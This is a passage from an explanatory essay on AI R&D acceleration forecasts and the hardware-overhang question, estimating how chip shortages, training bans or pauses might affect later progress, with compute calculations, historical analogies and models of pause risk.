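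The results are also compatible with METR's. An AI model can double a research group's pace by writing code and running experiments while people choose the ideas and catch the mistakes. An intelligence explosion without more chips requires AI to choose ideas and catch mistakes well too.

### How far apart the forecasts are

In August 2025, before most of this evidence existed, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) how likely it was that the growth of effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up came just over a year later, though it covers only one company and uses a different measure.

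Some readers of METR's assessment now expect much faster change. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise says full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Both extrapolations assume that a trend measured while Anthropic was adding chips would continue at the same pace even if its chip supply couldn't keep up.

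That month, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

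AI's work in mathematics shows that it can come up with difficult ideas, which matters a lot if Davidson is right about substitution. But mathematics is only a partial guide to AI research, because a computer can check a formal proof without training a new model, while some ideas in AI can only be tested with a large training run.

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

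If Patel's forecast is right, nearly all the chips that matter will come from existing or already planned factories, because a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years to build. Erdil's date leaves time for two or three more generations of factories, and for a long slump in chip spending to delay AGI by years.

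## Could a hardware delay be followed by a sudden jump?

A chip shortage or a ban on training would hold AI back, but chips and better algorithms might accumulate in the meantime, and developers could use them all at once when the obstacle went away. Forecasters call such a reserve a hardware overhang, meaning a stock of compute that is larger than current AI software can use well but that new software could exploit immediately. With a large enough overhang, several years of delay might end in a few months of very fast progress.

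### Where the idea came from

The argument was originally about slow software rather than scarce chips. In October 2010, Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman gave a talk about what would happen if computers kept improving while researchers struggled to find the algorithms for human-level AI. Sandberg (2010) summarised their reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer*. Human-level AI that comes early will probably need about as much hardware as its developers can afford, so they can't immediately run many more copies. If it comes late, hardware will be cheap enough for them to run a great many copies straight away. Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue for a transition that was both late and smooth.

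Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made the same point in a 2012 paper, under the name "computing overhang". The philosopher Nick Bostrom then made it widely known in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group on the book, gives Bostrom's basic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because a project can grow many times over just by buying more chips. In a later chapter, summarised in *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom adds that an overhang would leave people less time to respond and give small, possibly careless projects a better chance.

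One participant in the reading group objected that if hardware was cheap and useful, developers would already be using a lot of it before AI reached human level. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* likewise argues that any promising AI would already be running near the limit of the available hardware. This objection looks stronger now than it did in 2014, because the leading developers buy nearly all the chips they can get. But it holds only if developers are free to use those chips, which they wouldn't be under a ban on large training runs.

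Writers have since used the term in several ways. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) applies it to a world that already has enough chips to run many powerful AI systems when someone develops the first one. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a forum post, found no agreed definition and suggested measuring how far developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs.

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it had used all of them at 30% of peak speed for a single 100-day run, it would have performed about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, nine times as much as xAI used for Grok 4. That is about 16 months of progress at the usual fivefold annual growth in training compute. This rough estimate is an upper limit, because OpenAI would have had to stop serving customers and connect chips at many different sites.

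### How many copies could a training cluster run?

Spare computing capacity also appears whenever a training run ends. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the chips used for training can then run many copies of the finished model.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^27 FLOP over 100 days. Its cluster must perform about 1.16 × 10^20 FLOP per second, which takes roughly 390,000 H100s at 30% of peak speed. If the model uses 10^12 parameters for each token, producing a token takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. At 50 tokens per second for each copy,

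copies = (1.16 × 10^20) ÷ (2 × 10^12 × 50) ≈ 1.16 million

Inference usually uses chips less efficiently than training does. If it were a tenth as efficient, the cluster could run about 116,000 copies. Running around the clock, they would match the hours of about 490,000 people working 40-hour weeks.

Surprisingly, the size of the model hardly matters. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token and inference about two, so the number of parameters cancels out:

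copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time × tokens per second for each copy)

Each copy of a bigger model needs more compute, but the developer also needs a bigger cluster to train the model on the same text in the same time. In this example, the developer trains the model on about 167 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI's estimates of the world's inference capacity provide a check. They assume the model is Kimi K2.6, which uses about 32 billion parameters per token. If output is inversely proportional to the parameters used per token, the example cluster could run about 600,000 copies with 8,000-token prompts but only 15,000 with 128,000-token prompts. Copies working on large research projects would need long prompts, so the lower figure may be closer to what a developer would get at first.

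The number of copies would then grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms together cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload to a quarter or less each year. At that rate, a budget that paid for 15,000 copies would pay for at least 60,000 a year later and 240,000 the year after that.

Diverting the rest of the world's chips would add far more. The stock at the end of 2025 was about 52 times the size of this cluster, enough for 6 million copies at the one-tenth efficiency. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) considers hundreds of millions of AI systems with mind-like traits possible by the early 2030s. That category is much broader, mostly virtual friends and assistants, but there could plausibly be enough chips for that many. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it could support 100 million copies of the example model by the end of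 2028, even without better algorithms.

A developer can run these copies whether or not a delay came first. But if chips keep accumulating during the delay, the first AGI will start with more copies than it would have without one. The copies would still need chips that are also used to serve customers and run experiments, and they would tend to make the same mistakes.

### Does slowing AI now make later progress faster?

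In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument to justify moving quickly. The argument is that no large reserve of compute can build up if developers always use most of what is available. The book's website calls this an excuse, because Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware. That criticism of Altman is fair, but the argument could still be right.

A better reply is that fast progress also leads to more chips being made, because successful AI attracts the money to buy them. The book's website adds that a jump could still happen if every chip were already in use, because an AI that needed much of the world's compute might soon discover algorithms that let a thousand copies of it run on the same hardware.

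The effect of a delay depends on what keeps growing while it lasts. The table compares four versions of a two-year delay, assuming that training compute normally grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. It measures the remaining delay against the old trend in effective compute.

| During the two years | Possible jump in effective compute at the end | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|
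| No larger training runs, but chips and algorithms improve as usual | 225-fold | none |
| No larger training runs or better algorithms, but chips accumulate as usual | 25-fold | 10 months |
| No growth in compute, but algorithms improve as usual | none | 14 months |
| No growth in compute, and algorithms improve half as fast | none | 19 months |

Even the 225-fold jump only returns AI to its old trend. Progress is faster after the delay than before it, but AGI doesn't come earlier than it would have without the delay.

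The last row is the most realistic for a chip shortage, because fewer experiments mean slower algorithmic progress, as in the model Whitfill and colleagues use. Any algorithmic improvements go into new models right away, so they don't build up into a reserve either.

The jumps in the first two rows are probably too large. Developers would have trouble increasing a training run 225-fold in one step, since methods that work at one size can fail at another. If they scaled up sixfold at a time, they would need three runs, or about ten months at 100 days each. They would also have missed two years of revenue from new models and of learning from customers where those models fail.

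The necessary clusters would also be missing when a ban ended. A cluster for a much larger run takes years to build, and few investors would pay for one while the ban prevented its use. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* mentions an economic model in which the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, but calls that result dubious because the returns are so uncertain.

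### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external paused a steady trend and progress then rapidly returned to that trend, but found no good example.

The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though not quite back to the old trend. The US navy between the world wars came up as another possible case in a later discussion of the search, but the navies of other great powers showed no such pattern.

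AI Impacts suggests three reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with lasting rules. American biologists paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, for example, and the rules are still stricter than before the pause. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field they expect to stay restricted. Finally, a ban on a technology reduces demand for its inputs, so AI chips would improve more slowly if developers couldn't train new models.

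The last reason has weakened since AI Impacts published its search in 2023. Serving customers now takes about half of OpenAI's compute, and that demand for chips would continue during a ban on training. The historical record is also a limited guide because few technologies have had an input that grows as fast as AI compute. Two years of improvement in car engines would hardly affect a speed record, but the stock of AI compute would grow almost sevenfold in that time at 2.6-fold a year.

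Fibre-optic cables caught up with their earlier trend after a pause. AI Impacts sets this case aside because the pause had a technical cause. Engineers needed three separate improvements before the next generation would work. That makes it a poor comparison for a ban, but a technical problem could also delay a new generation of AI chips.

AI has already used up one large overhang. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that before ChatGPT's release in 2022, factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. The factories could switch to AI chips fairly easily, and huge amounts of text and office work were already digital. AI computing capacity grew 1,000-fold between the start of 2022 and May 2026, but this took more than four years because companies still had to make the chips and build the data centres.

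### Which delays leave chips idle?

During a shortage of memory or wafers, almost no chips sit idle. In May 2026, rental prices were rising even for four-year-old H100s, according to Second Thoughts. When the shortage ends, growth can speed up only until another input runs short.

Power shortages are different because a developer may already own chips that it can't plug in. Suppose a developer's compute normally grows fourfold a year, and it has six months of chip deliveries in storage. Connecting all those chips would double its compute, making up for the six months it lost. In practice, sites get power at different times, and a developer that expects a long wait will order fewer chips.

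Trade restrictions can also strand finished chips. The roughly 600,000 H200s sitting in Hong Kong in autumn 2026 equal about 30% of the compute China may have had at the end of 2025. If Chinese developers received them all, they would gain about three months of growth at the worldwide rate. A blockade of Taiwan could strand chips too, but probably not many, because the factories would soon have to cut production.

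A financial slump could leave a larger reserve of idle chips. If customers stopped paying for AI, data centres would have spare capacity that a developer with a better algorithm could rent cheaply. The five best-equipped developers had about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so taking over all the rest would multiply their combined compute by 2.5. At fourfold annual growth, that increase would normally take about eight months. Chipmakers would have cancelled new factories during the slump, so growth after the jump would be slower.

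### How large could a jump be?

The largest jumps would follow a long pause on AI software while factories kept making chips. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed something close to this in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare.

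Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises the plan because compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. Researchers could use it to make AI safer, but it would also be available for an intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes such an explosion about five times as fast:

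speed-up = 5^(log10 of the growth in compute)

| Growth in compute during the pause | Speed-up | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 2 times | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 5 times | 10 weeks |
| 100-fold | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| 10,000-fold | 625 times | less than a day |

The bottom row is hard to believe. A 100-day training run can't fit into an explosion that lasts a day, so nearly all the progress would have to come from changes that don't need long training runs. The 100-fold growth in compute by 2033 is also faster than the recent trend of 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, compute would grow about 18-fold in three years and the explosion would take seven weeks, which is still very fast. Forethought warns that unused software ideas would build up as well.

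A software intelligence explosion could be abrupt even without a pause. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a roughly 60% chance that one would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year. A reserve of chips would make it even faster.

Faster catch-up isn't necessarily more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses while its compute keeps growing, then moves through each later level of capability more quickly, so it spends less time with each dangerous model. In the paper's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the developer waits, but reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the total risk because the developer is waiting with a more dangerous model.

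This result assumes that the danger of each step rises only in proportion to speed. If moving twice as fast more than doubles the danger, even an early pause could backfire. Limiting chips as well as software would reduce the risk of backfiring. If a deal limited compute to doubling by 2033, the AI Futures Project's estimate would imply a 1.6-fold speed-up, so the explosion that would have taken a year would still take more than seven months.
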